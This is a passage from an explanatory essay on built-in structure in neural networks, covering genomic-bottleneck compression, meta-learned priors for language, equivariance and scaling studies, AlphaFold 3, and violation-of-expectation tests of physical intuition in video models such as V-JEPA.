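3. The g-network is too small to do this exactly. Its approximation replaces all the p-network's weights except the ten output offsets, which are too few to be worth compressing.
4. The p-network trains on another 10,000 pictures from this new starting point, and the cycle repeats, 500 times in all.

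Training on the task moves the weights towards values that work, and each replacement moves them back towards values that a short rule can describe. The aim is to find weights that satisfy both conditions. Shuvaev and colleagues write it as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where G is the genome, E₀ is the p-network's error before it has had any training from that genome, H is the genome's size, and γ sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

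In this procedure, what the p-network learns changes the genome directly, as in Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is biologically unrealistic but chose it for speed. It doesn't affect whether a small genome can hold the skill.

A network can be given knowledge before it learns, at least for simple tasks. The table shows accuracy on new pictures, including results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Guessing would score 10% in every row.

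| Task | Compression | Before training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a g-network helps only by producing weights of a suitable size. When they shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy on digits dropped to 10%, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster afterwards, which suggests that suitable sizes do help with later learning.

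The digit network is a nativist machine by Long's definition because it starts with knowledge about one particular subject. That knowledge came from tens of thousands of labelled digits, so the knowledge is innate only relative to any training the finished network receives later.

### A head start without faster learning

The network that started at 76% improved no faster from there than a network with random starting weights did after reaching 76%. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted its learning curve along the time axis, the two curves overlapped. The genome had let the network skip the early part of training but did not shorten the rest.

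Results on new tasks were mixed. A network built from the digit genome learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the digits, somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that both sets are too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

The genome trained on CIFAR-10 did better when the new task was to read photographed house numbers. Copying all the weights of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one. The genome worked equally well with 92 times fewer numbers. Its benefit came from the early layers. A network that took only its first layer from the genome reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied from the ordinary network. Taking only the last two layers from the genome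 made learning slower than starting from random weights. This makes sense if early layers detect things like edges, which occur in any photograph, while the last layers are specialised for distinguishing CIFAR-10 categories, such as cats and aeroplanes.

The method also worked for learning from reward. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well in its first games as a trained one. In another task, networks had to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. Those that started from random weights often learned odd solutions, such as tumbling or gliding upside down, but networks built from a genome ran normally. They also adapted faster when gravity increased by half. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck discourages solutions that depend on quirks of the training environment. This is plausible, though the compression in the cheetah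 task was only 4.9-fold.

The compression ratios are less impressive than they look, because engineers can often shrink an ordinary network tenfold by deleting 90% of its weights, with little loss. The remaining compression is still substantial, but it is far from the factor of a million that the human cortex would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method should scale because N neurons need labels of only log₂N binary digits, which is 34 digits each for ten billion neurons. But this gives the size of the smallest g-network that could tell the neurons apart, and one that could wire up anything useful might have to be much larger.

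*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applied the idea to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. In one task, the network read a string of bits and had to report whether the number of 1s among the last n bits was odd, for every n up to some maximum. The network was a chain of modules with identical internal wiring, and it gained a module each time it mastered another value of n. The researchers trained the connections between modules either directly or through a g-network that took the two neurons and the module's position in the chain as input.

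With 80 neurons per module, each new link in the chain adds 6,400 weights to train directly, whereas the g-network hardly grew as the chain got longer. Networks with small modules also tolerated random changes to generated weights better than changes to directly trained ones. However, some g-networks were slow to start learning, depending on their initial weights.

The g-network generated very similar links from module to module, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for direct training. A compact rule suits this task because each extra bit requires the same operation. The g-network was trained alongside the rest of the system, so the experiment is evidence that a short rule can generate the links of a working network, but not that the network would work before any learning.

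### Starting weights that make learning quick

The genomic bottleneck optimises what a network can do before it learns, whereas meta-learning, or learning to learn, optimises the learning itself. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta et al., 2023) describes meta-learning as two loops. In the inner loop, a learner works on one task. The outer loop runs through many tasks and changes the learner so that it does better in the inner loop. The outer loop could change the size of each weight update, or even the whole learning algorithm. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a widely used method, changes only the starting weights.

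MAML differs from pretraining in what it minimises. If E_L(w) is the error on task L with weights w, and U_L(w) is what the weights become after a short period of training on L, then

pretraining minimises the average of E_L(w),

MAML minimises the average of E_L(U_L(w)).

For example, take a network with a single weight w and two tasks with errors (w − 1)² and 0.1(w + 1)². Pretraining on both gives w ≈ 0.82, close to the ideal weight for the first task, because being the same distance from the ideal weight produces ten times as much error there. Suppose the network then gets one training step on whichever task it faces, and this step subtracts half the slope of the error from w. On the first task, one step leads to exactly w = 1 from any starting point. On the second, it covers only a tenth of the distance to −1. The best starting weight for MAML is therefore −1. This gives an error of 4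 on the first task before training, but after one step the error is zero on either task.

### Distilling a preference for simple languages

MAML set the starting weights of the network, mentioned earlier, that learned artificial languages from a tenth of the usual data. MAML is one part of a three-step method that McCoy and Griffiths call inductive bias distillation.

The first step is to write down the desired bias as a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Here each hypothesis is an artificial language, meaning a set of strings that follow a rule. The rules are built from a few primitives, such as joining two pieces, choosing between two pieces, and repeating a piece any number of times. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B" gives ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. Another primitive synchronises separate parts of a string. Rules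 that use fewer primitives have higher probability, so the prior favours simple languages.

The second step is to draw 25,000 languages from this prior, along with example strings from each. The third is to train a network on them. McCoy and Griffiths used an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to predict the next symbol in each string. For every language, the program copied the network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. It then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

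The resulting network approached the symbolic learner's performance and was much faster. It takes at most five minutes to learn a language, while the symbolic learner takes between one minute and seven days. McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages, which worked substantially worse than MAML. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) extended the method from languages to concepts.

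Unlike the symbolic learner, the network is fast enough for real English. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. The practised network scored 19.66 and an ordinary one 19.75. The difference was consistent across runs but tiny, as expected with plenty of data. In the 2023 preprint, which also reported results for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, the practised network scored 51.2 and the ordinary one 57.4.

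The researchers also tested the networks on pairs of sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room is blue" and "The book was on the chair in the room is blue". A network passes if it gives "is blue" a higher probability in the first sentence than in the second. The practised network did slightly better than the ordinary one on all four collections of pairs. On two of them, most of the advantage came from sentences with repeated structures, like a chain of phrases beginning with "on", "in" and "by". Without those sentences, the practised network scored 0.731 on one collection and the ordinary one scored 0.733.

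To test whether the network had acquired the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths removed one primitive at a time from the practice languages. Networks that had practised without repetition were much worse at learning new artificial languages that needed it. On English, practising without repetition made networks worse at repeated structures on average, but so did practising without the primitive that keeps parts in step. When a sentence appeared twice, the practised network's predictions also improved more on the second reading than the ordinary network's did. McCoy and Griffiths had expected the keeping-in-step primitive to cause this, but the effect was the same without it. They conclude that the method transfers a bias reliably within the kind of data the network practised on, but less predictably beyond it.

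The method lets researchers give a network a particular bias and see how it then learns from what children hear, which could be useful in the debate over innate grammar. The paper doesn't claim that children get their biases this way.

### A preference or a toolkit?

Researchers disagree about what practice gives the network. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that practice builds useful mechanisms into the weights, such as a counter, which later training can use. They argue that the network has no general preference for simple languages.

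They tested this by changing the practice languages. If networks absorb a preference for simplicity, practising mostly on complicated languages should make them worse, but it made no noticeable difference. A single practice language could help as much as 5,000 if it required a mechanism like counting. One such language contains abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on. Languages that needed no such mechanism gave little or no benefit. When they repeated the experiment with GRUs, recurrent networks that resemble LSTMs but can't count in the same way, practice didn't help at all.

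I find no result from McCoy and Griffiths that rules this account out, because a network never trained on repetition would lack both a preference for it and the mechanisms to handle it.

The removal experiment fits either explanation. The evidence for mechanisms is still indirect, because Goodale and colleagues inferred that the counters existed by comparing which networks benefited, and did not look for them in the activations.

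*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling starting weights a "prior". A prior in the usual sense counts against unlikely hypotheses for as long as the learner learns, whereas enough training can overwrite starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained on small samples for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network began to overfit, getting better on the training strings and worse on new ones. They report this pattern across all 56 test languages.

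Goodale and colleagues also criticise McCoy and Griffiths for scoring the network on only the 25 most common strings in each language. For a language like ab, aabb, aaabbb, a network can get a perfect score just by handling short strings. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 a's, the practised network predicted the end of the string correctly up to 38 a's, then began stopping too early. The symbolic learner found the actual rule, which works for any length. The network did generalise from 16 to 38, and stopping earlier and earlier looks like the behaviour of an inexact counter, so this result fits well with Goodale and colleagues' account.

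The word "prior" may be defensible. Short training can't move the weights far from where they started, so it favours solutions near the starting point, much as a prior would. Mathematicians have proved a version of this for simple linear models. Well and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't cover networks like this one, and that nothing guarantees the favoured solutions would match the prior that McCoy and Griffiths wrote down. They seem right. But the practised network still has an inductive bias in the usual sense, since it generalises differently from an ordinary network given the same few examples.

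Other methods come closer to a prior in the strict sense. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, use many datasets to learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single starting point. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that reusable mechanisms could be spread through most of a MAML-trained network, while weights near the output control which ones are used for a new task and how they are combined.

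### Face and number detectors in random networks

A network has some structure even when nobody has put knowledge into its weights. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and two 2021 studies found that they also contain units that respond selectively to faces or to particular numbers of objects. Both studies used the layout of AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising images.

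In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues showed an untrained network pictures of faces, other objects and scrambled faces. They matched the pictures for simple properties like brightness and contrast so that these couldn't explain a difference in response. Some units responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. A simple classifier trained on these units' activations could tell whether a new picture contained a face.

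In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues used pictures of dots to look for number detectors. More dots usually means more total dot area, so they included sets of pictures that held such properties constant. They counted a unit as number-selective only if its response depended on the number of dots and not on which set the picture came from, and they found many such units.

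Their explanation is that some units in earlier layers respond more as the number of dots rises and others respond less, and that random weights sometimes combine the two in a way that produces a peak. Here is a made-up example in which a later unit adds two such responses, subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
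| Falling unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Later unit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The later unit responds most to three dots, although nobody designed or trained it to do so. With tens of thousands of units in a layer, some will have suitable weights by chance.

These findings weaken one argument for nativism. If a newborn animal has neurons that respond selectively to faces, it doesn't follow that its genes specify a face detector, because random wiring within a suitable layout might be enough. The layout matters, since even an untrained AlexNet has convolution and pooling built in.

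The findings are much weaker evidence that a random network innately represents faces. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for various other objects, so faces are not special in the network. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. Selectivity that arises in a random network could help explain how those monkeys told faces apart from other things, but not why they preferred them.

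A network can also contain information that nothing uses. The face units carry information about faces, but a classifier had to be trained on labelled pictures to turn their activity into an answer, and a network with different random weights would need a new classifier. The digit network built from a genome needs no separate classifier, because its own output units correctly identify 94% of new digits before any training, compared with 10% for a network with random weights.

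## Does built-in structure still help when data and computing power are plentiful?

The digit network's inherited head start matters less when there is time to train the network fully. If data and computing power keep getting cheaper, perhaps all built-in advantages will shrink in this way, and engineers should stop designing them into networks.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), made the best-known argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that over the first 70 years of AI, researchers often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems, which always helped in the short term but in the long run stopped helping and even held back progress. In his account, the breakthroughs eventually came from the opposite approach, which used ever more computation for search and learning.

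Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, which leaves adding knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it win. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.

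He also goes beyond the history to advise engineers to build in only general methods for discovering things, not simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. Some of those ideas are on Marcus's list of candidates for innate machinery.

Sutton's vision example doesn't fit this advice very well. He writes that modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but these are built-in assumptions about space and symmetry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in 2019, pointing out that people designed convolutional networks to handle objects anywhere in the picture.

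How much the bitter lesson rules out depends on how one reads it. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. Sutton's later remarks are mostly closer to the soft reading. He called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of history, which needn't hold for the next 70 years (*Richard Sutton*, interview by Patel, 2025). He also said there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and that it conflicts with learning only in practice, because people who are fond of what they already know tend to neglect learning (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital). Even so, he wants an agent that "contains nothing specific to the world", though he expects future textbooks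 to recommend building in some good domain knowledge (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026).

The history supports the soft reading, but it can't show what any particular piece of built-in structure contributes, because the winning and losing systems differed in many ways. Most of Sutton's examples also concern human expertise, such as how good players choose moves, which is only roughly right, whereas a symmetry can be exactly right.

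### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In image recognition, a vision transformer builds in fewer assumptions about position than a convolutional network. It cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It still applies the same weights to every patch, but it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

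Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in 2020 and trained it on collections of different sizes. With 1.3 million labelled pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million, the two were about level. With 303 million, it scored 88.6% on the standard ImageNet test, against 87.5% for a convolutional network, and its pretraining took about a quarter as much computing time. As Sutton would have predicted, the more general design overtook the one with more built-in assumptions once it had enough data.

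Later work complicated this finding. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained vision transformers on the 1.3 million pictures alone and, with a better training procedure, raised the accuracy of a mid-sized model from 77.9% to 83.1%. The procedure relied heavily on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures (cropped, shifted or mirrored, for example) under the same labels. Training on the shifted copies teaches a network some of what convolution builds in.

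Convolutional networks improved too. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues raised an older one's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8% just by training it the way vision transformers are trained. The next year, researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures. The best reached 90.4%, comparable to vision transformers with similar computing budgets.

The original result therefore partly reflected training procedures. Augmentation can make up for much of what a vision transformer lacks when data is scarce. With plentiful data, convolution no longer gives a network much of an advantage, but it doesn't seem to hold the network back either, which is a better result for built-in structure than Sutton's third claim would suggest.

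### What equivariance means

Convolution is one case of a more general property. A function f is equivariant under a group G of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in G and every input x. In other words, transforming the input transforms the output in the same way.

For example, suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule, and for one atom it predicts (2, 1), meaning two units to the right and one up. If we rotate the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the predicted force should rotate with it and become (−1, 2). The molecule's energy is a single number that shouldn't change. This special case, f(g·x) = f(x), is called invariance. Convolution is equivariant under shifts, and pooling makes the result invariant.

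An equivariant network has this property whatever its weights are, whereas augmentation only encourages it.

### How much data can a symmetry save?

Suppose a machine has to learn a yes/no rule about pictures of two by two pixels, each black or white. There are 16 such pictures, so a learner that memorises answers needs 16 examples. Now suppose the answer stays the same when the picture is rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. The four pictures with one black pixel are rotations of each other, so one example gives the answer for all four. The 16 pictures fall into six such families, so a learner with this symmetry built in needs only six examples, one from each family.

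| Picture size | Possible pictures | Families under rotation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 16 | 6 | 2.7-fold |
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 140 | 3.7-fold |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 16,456 | 3.98-fold |

The saving is a little under fourfold because some pictures, such as an all-black one, look the same after a rotation and so have fewer than four versions. Such pictures become rare as picture size grows. In general, a symmetry group of size |G| can cut the number of examples by a factor of up to |G|.

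Real networks don't memorise one answer at a time, so they may save more or less than this. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure the saving. The inputs were points on a flat ring, and their labels alternated in a pattern that repeated n times around it, for n from 1 to 12. An equivariant network ran the same small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the results, while a plain network processed the point once. Adly recorded how many examples each needed to reach 80% accuracy.

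A larger n also makes the pattern finer and harder to learn, so Adly compared the networks with each other, using the slope of

log₂(N_plain / N_equivariant) against log₂ n,

where N is the number of examples needed. If the symmetry saves a factor of exactly n, the slope is 1.0. Adly measured 1.28. With twelve rotations, for example, the plain network needed 6,400 examples and the equivariant one 400, a 16-fold saving where the ideal is 12-fold. The training sets doubled in size at each step, so the measured savings could only be powers of two.

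This is weak evidence for the exact rate. Adly's more cautious 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so it is consistent with no increase in the saving. A repeat with more closely spaced training set sizes gave −0.82, with an even wider interval. The case of four rotations doesn't help establish the rate either, because in a repeat of the original experiment the equivariant network reached the target with 50 examples, the smallest training set Adly tried, and might have needed fewer.

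Adly is more confident about a comparison with a network that had the wrong symmetry, which averaged over the same number of copies but turned them by the wrong angle, such as 63° instead of 90°. As the number of rotations grew, this network fell clearly behind the one that used the right angle. It also seemed to do worse than the plain network, but the results were too uncertain to confirm that difference.

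### Does the advantage last as computation grows?

Needing less data is a smaller advantage when researchers can generate as much as they like. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) used a physics simulator to produce 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Given a scene at two moments, a network had to predict the position of every object at the next moment. The researchers compared a standard transformer with one equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Even the standard transformer had some built-in structure, because both networks moved each object as a rigid body. This constraint substantially improved the predictions.

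With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard one's at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and reduced the number of different examples. The gap widened, but augmentation largely closed it when the standard transformer was trained on each example thousands of times, with a new random transformation each time. With unlimited fresh data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still had the lower error. So augmentation made up for a shortage of data, but not for the computation a network uses to learn the symmetry.

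Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the force on every atom. In all of the networks, atoms repeatedly pass information to their neighbours. One had no built-in rotational symmetry. The other three did, but described geometry in increasing detail:

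- EGNN tracks directions in space as well as plain numbers
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms
- eSEN uses finer descriptions of how things vary with direction

Both studies fitted the error with a formula of the form

error ≈ A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The computation C needed for training is proportional to N × D. If an engineer divides it in the best way between a larger network and more data, the error falls as 1/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

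| Task and network | α (weights) | β (data) | γ (computation) | Fall in error from 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects, standard | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 46% |
| Solid objects, equivariant | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Molecules, no symmetry | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Molecules, EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Molecules, GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 45% |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 59% |

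The two tasks measure error differently, so only rows for the same task are comparable. For solid objects, the equivariant transformer gained more from extra data but less from extra weights. γ was the same for both transformers within the margin of error, so the equivariant transformer's lead stayed roughly constant. For molecules, α and β both rose with the amount of built-in geometry, so the gap widened as computation grew.

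### Why do the two studies disagree?

The answer may depend partly on the task. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that an equivariant network can represent free movement and gravity with very few weights, but that detecting collisions precisely takes a lot of ordinary computation, where built-in geometry helps less. In a molecule, the directions and angles between atoms affect every force, so built-in geometry could go on helping for longer as data and computing power grow.

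The networks also differ in more than symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotation, yet their γ ranges from 0.20 to 0.39. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that eSEN scaled better when they gave it more detailed descriptions of direction, which did not change its symmetry. Much of the growing advantage therefore seems to come from richer descriptions of geometry. EGNN and the unconstrained network offer the closest comparison for symmetry itself, and their γ differs by only about 0.05. Brehmer and colleagues kept their two transformers as similar as they could, so theirs is the cleaner test of symmetry, though on only one task.

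The studies agree more about augmentation than their conclusions suggest. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network on 1% of their data, repeated 100 times. It began to overfit without augmentation. When they augmented the data, it improved with computation at the same rate as on fresh data, but eSEN's lead still grew. They also added a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, which made training take six times as much computation per molecule and left γ unchanged.

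The studies also measured computation differently. Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations in an idealised way, and two of their networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. Equivariant networks often use graphics processors inefficiently, so counting operations can make them seem faster to train than they are. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours on identical processors as well as operations, and the gap grew by both measures. This makes their result more useful to an engineer with a fixed budget.

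Results can also depend on how the network is used after training. An ordinary network can process several rotated copies of an input and average the answers, after rotating any directional outputs back. For molecules, this reduced the error by a roughly constant factor, and extra copies soon stopped helping. The effect was much larger in Adly's experiment, where a network trained on rotated copies never reached 80% accuracy with four or more rotations when it saw each test point only once, but matched the equivariant network exactly with averaging. They matched because Adly's equivariant network is itself a plain network averaged over rotated copies. The training procedure also scored only the average over the copies, so the network was not trained to be right about any single copy. Its failure without averaging is therefore weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, which scores each copy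 separately. Averaging also would not turn a plain network into eSEN, which builds the symmetry into its internal layers.

### AlphaFold 3 dropped a symmetry

The most prominent system to give up equivariance is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold 2 treated the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece and positioned the pieces using calculations that don't depend on which way the whole protein faces. AlphaFold 3 replaced this stage with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. The diffusion model works on plain coordinates with no built-in rotational symmetry, and its developers trained it on randomly rotated structures instead. Brehmer and colleagues cite this choice as one reason to doubt that equivariance is worthwhile.

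AlphaFold 3 predicts many kinds of molecular complex more accurately than earlier systems, so leaving out the symmetry didn't prevent success. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the developers changed many other things at the same time. Augmentation also took unusually little computation in AlphaFold 3, because the training program ran the main part of the network once for each structure and reused the result for 48 copies with different rotations and noise. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment with the penalty, every rotated copy had to go through the whole network.

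AlphaFold 3 dropped built-in structure more generally, which made some errors more likely. Many molecules come in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed forms, and on one standard test AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases, even though its input specified the correct form. AlphaFold 2 assembled proteins from templates of amino acids with the right handedness, so it was unlikely to make this mistake.

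### When does a built-in assumption pay?

The built-in assumption has to be true of the domain, and even simple symmetries are easy to get wrong. A network that ignores rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9, and Go's symmetries would mislead a chess program. Brehmer and colleagues dealt with a subtler case, falling objects. Turning a scene on its side doesn't make things fall sideways, so the laws of motion are symmetric only if the direction of gravity turns too. The researchers therefore gave their networks that direction as part of the input.

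Built-in structure also has to be fast to compute. In Brehmer and colleagues' results, the standard transformer's error falls as 1/C^0.268, where C is the amount of computation, so halving the error takes about 2^(1/0.268), or 13, times as much computation. Equivariance also roughly halved the error, so it would be worth using on that task unless it made training more than about 13 times slower for the same number of operations. The tenfold differences in training time that they observed would cancel most of this advantage.

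Finally, the assumption has to be hard to learn with the data and computation available. Shifts in photographs are easy to learn, because there are billions of photographs and an engineer can easily make shifted copies. Precise forces in molecules seem to be much harder, since augmentation didn't stop the gap from growing. Sutton's argument is strongest here, because a regularity that takes too much data or computation to learn this year may be practical to learn in ten years. But if Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's trend continues at larger scales, more computation makes the right built-in structure more valuable for some tasks. They trained only networks small enough to fit on a single processor, so it is still unknown whether the trend continues.

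## Can knowledge of objects and physics be learned from experience alone?

Most people who argue for innate structure have in mind something less abstract than rotational symmetry, such as the knowledge that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. In 2017, Marcus presented LeCun with a list of proposed innate machinery that included representations of objects, and LeCun replied that none of it was necessary. Researchers, including LeCun, have since tested this claim on networks that learn from video.

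### Core knowledge and how psychologists test for it

The nativist position on objects comes mainly from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her core knowledge thesis holds that infants start with basic systems that evolved long ago and are partly shared with other animals. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) gives three principles: objects hold together as they move (cohesion), follow continuous paths (continuity), and move only when something touches them (contact). *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) calls such systems "developmental start-up software" and suggests that machine learning may need them too.

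Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two similar events, one of which is physically impossible. Psychologists take longer looking at the impossible event as a sign of surprise. In Renée Baillargeon's best-known experiment, a screen swung up like a drawbridge towards an object hidden behind it, and sometimes appeared to pass through the space the object occupied. Infants as young as 3.5 months looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through that space, according to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*.

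One reason to be cautious about this method is that infants also look longer at things that are merely new. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, infants who saw one object impossibly turn into another looked no longer than infants who saw a new object. Another reason is that other measures give later ages for representing hidden objects. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often search there again after watching someone hide it elsewhere, though this may be because searching is harder than looking. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* measured infants' pupil size instead and found signs that 18-month-olds represent hidden objects, but no such signs in 10-month-olds.

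Even if looking time were a perfect measure, a result at 3.5 months wouldn't show that the knowledge is innate. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, equate 868 hours of video with about three months of waking life, so Baillargeon's youngest infants had already had roughly 1,000 hours of visual experience. That might be enough for a general learner to acquire this knowledge. Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, tested a system previously used to model concept and language learning. Given a small number of examples from eight miniature worlds, it learned that objects are rigid and persist. But these worlds are much simpler than everyday scenes, so ordinary video is a better test.

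### Learning physics by predicting video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It has two main components. An encoder turns video into a representation, and a predictor takes the representation of the visible parts and estimates the representation of the hidden parts. During training, both change so as to reduce

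error = |P(E(visible parts)) − E′(hidden parts)|,

where P is the predictor, E is the encoder, and E′ is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's recent weights. The network never has to predict pixels, so its representation can leave out details that are impossible to predict, like the exact flicker of leaves.

To turn this into a violation-of-expectation test, the researchers showed the trained network the first few frames of a clip and had it predict the representation of the frames that followed. They called the prediction error "surprise." They did this for pairs of videos that were alike except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network passed if its error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

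V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained copies scored close to chance, as did VideoMAEv2, which learns by predicting pixels. Two multimodal language models (language models that also accept images or video), Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored close to chance. They had to say in words which video was impossible. Both date from 2024, and their successors may do better.

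The high average on IntPhys covers a limited range of physics. A smaller version of V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape, but it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low, or that collisions were too rare in the training videos. They also chose the number of initial frames that gave the best score for each model and physical property, so the figures are best cases.

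They then reduced the training data to 128 hours of instructional videos. Accuracy on IntPhys stayed above 70% for every property tested. The network went through these videos about 2,000 times, because the researchers kept total processing at the equivalent of 30 years of video. The result therefore shows that a learner can do without much variety, but not that it can learn quickly. The source of the videos also mattered, since a network trained only on clips of people performing simple actions with objects scored near chance.

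Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't need to be hardwired. In Marcus's terms, V-JEPA has a fair amount of innate structure in its algorithms (a) and representational formats (r), including the rule for what to hide and the division of video into patches, but apparently no innate knowledge (k) about objects. If its scores show what they seem to show, LeCun was right that object permanence, at least, can be learned from experience.

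### A harder test, and video from a child's head

In June 2025, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses realistic scenes in which the camera often moves and objects stay hidden for longer. Every scene comes in four versions. A ball might roll straight on or bounce back, with or without a brick in its path, so each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. This prevents a network from passing just because one kind of motion is harder to predict.

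| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

Cosmos, which predicts a compressed code for video, also did well on the old test and no better than chance on the new one. Limited memory may explain part of the drop. V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, while the new clips last about ten seconds, so the network may no longer have access to the frames in which the hidden object was visible. That would be a serious limitation, but it wouldn't show that the network failed to learn how objects behave over shorter periods.

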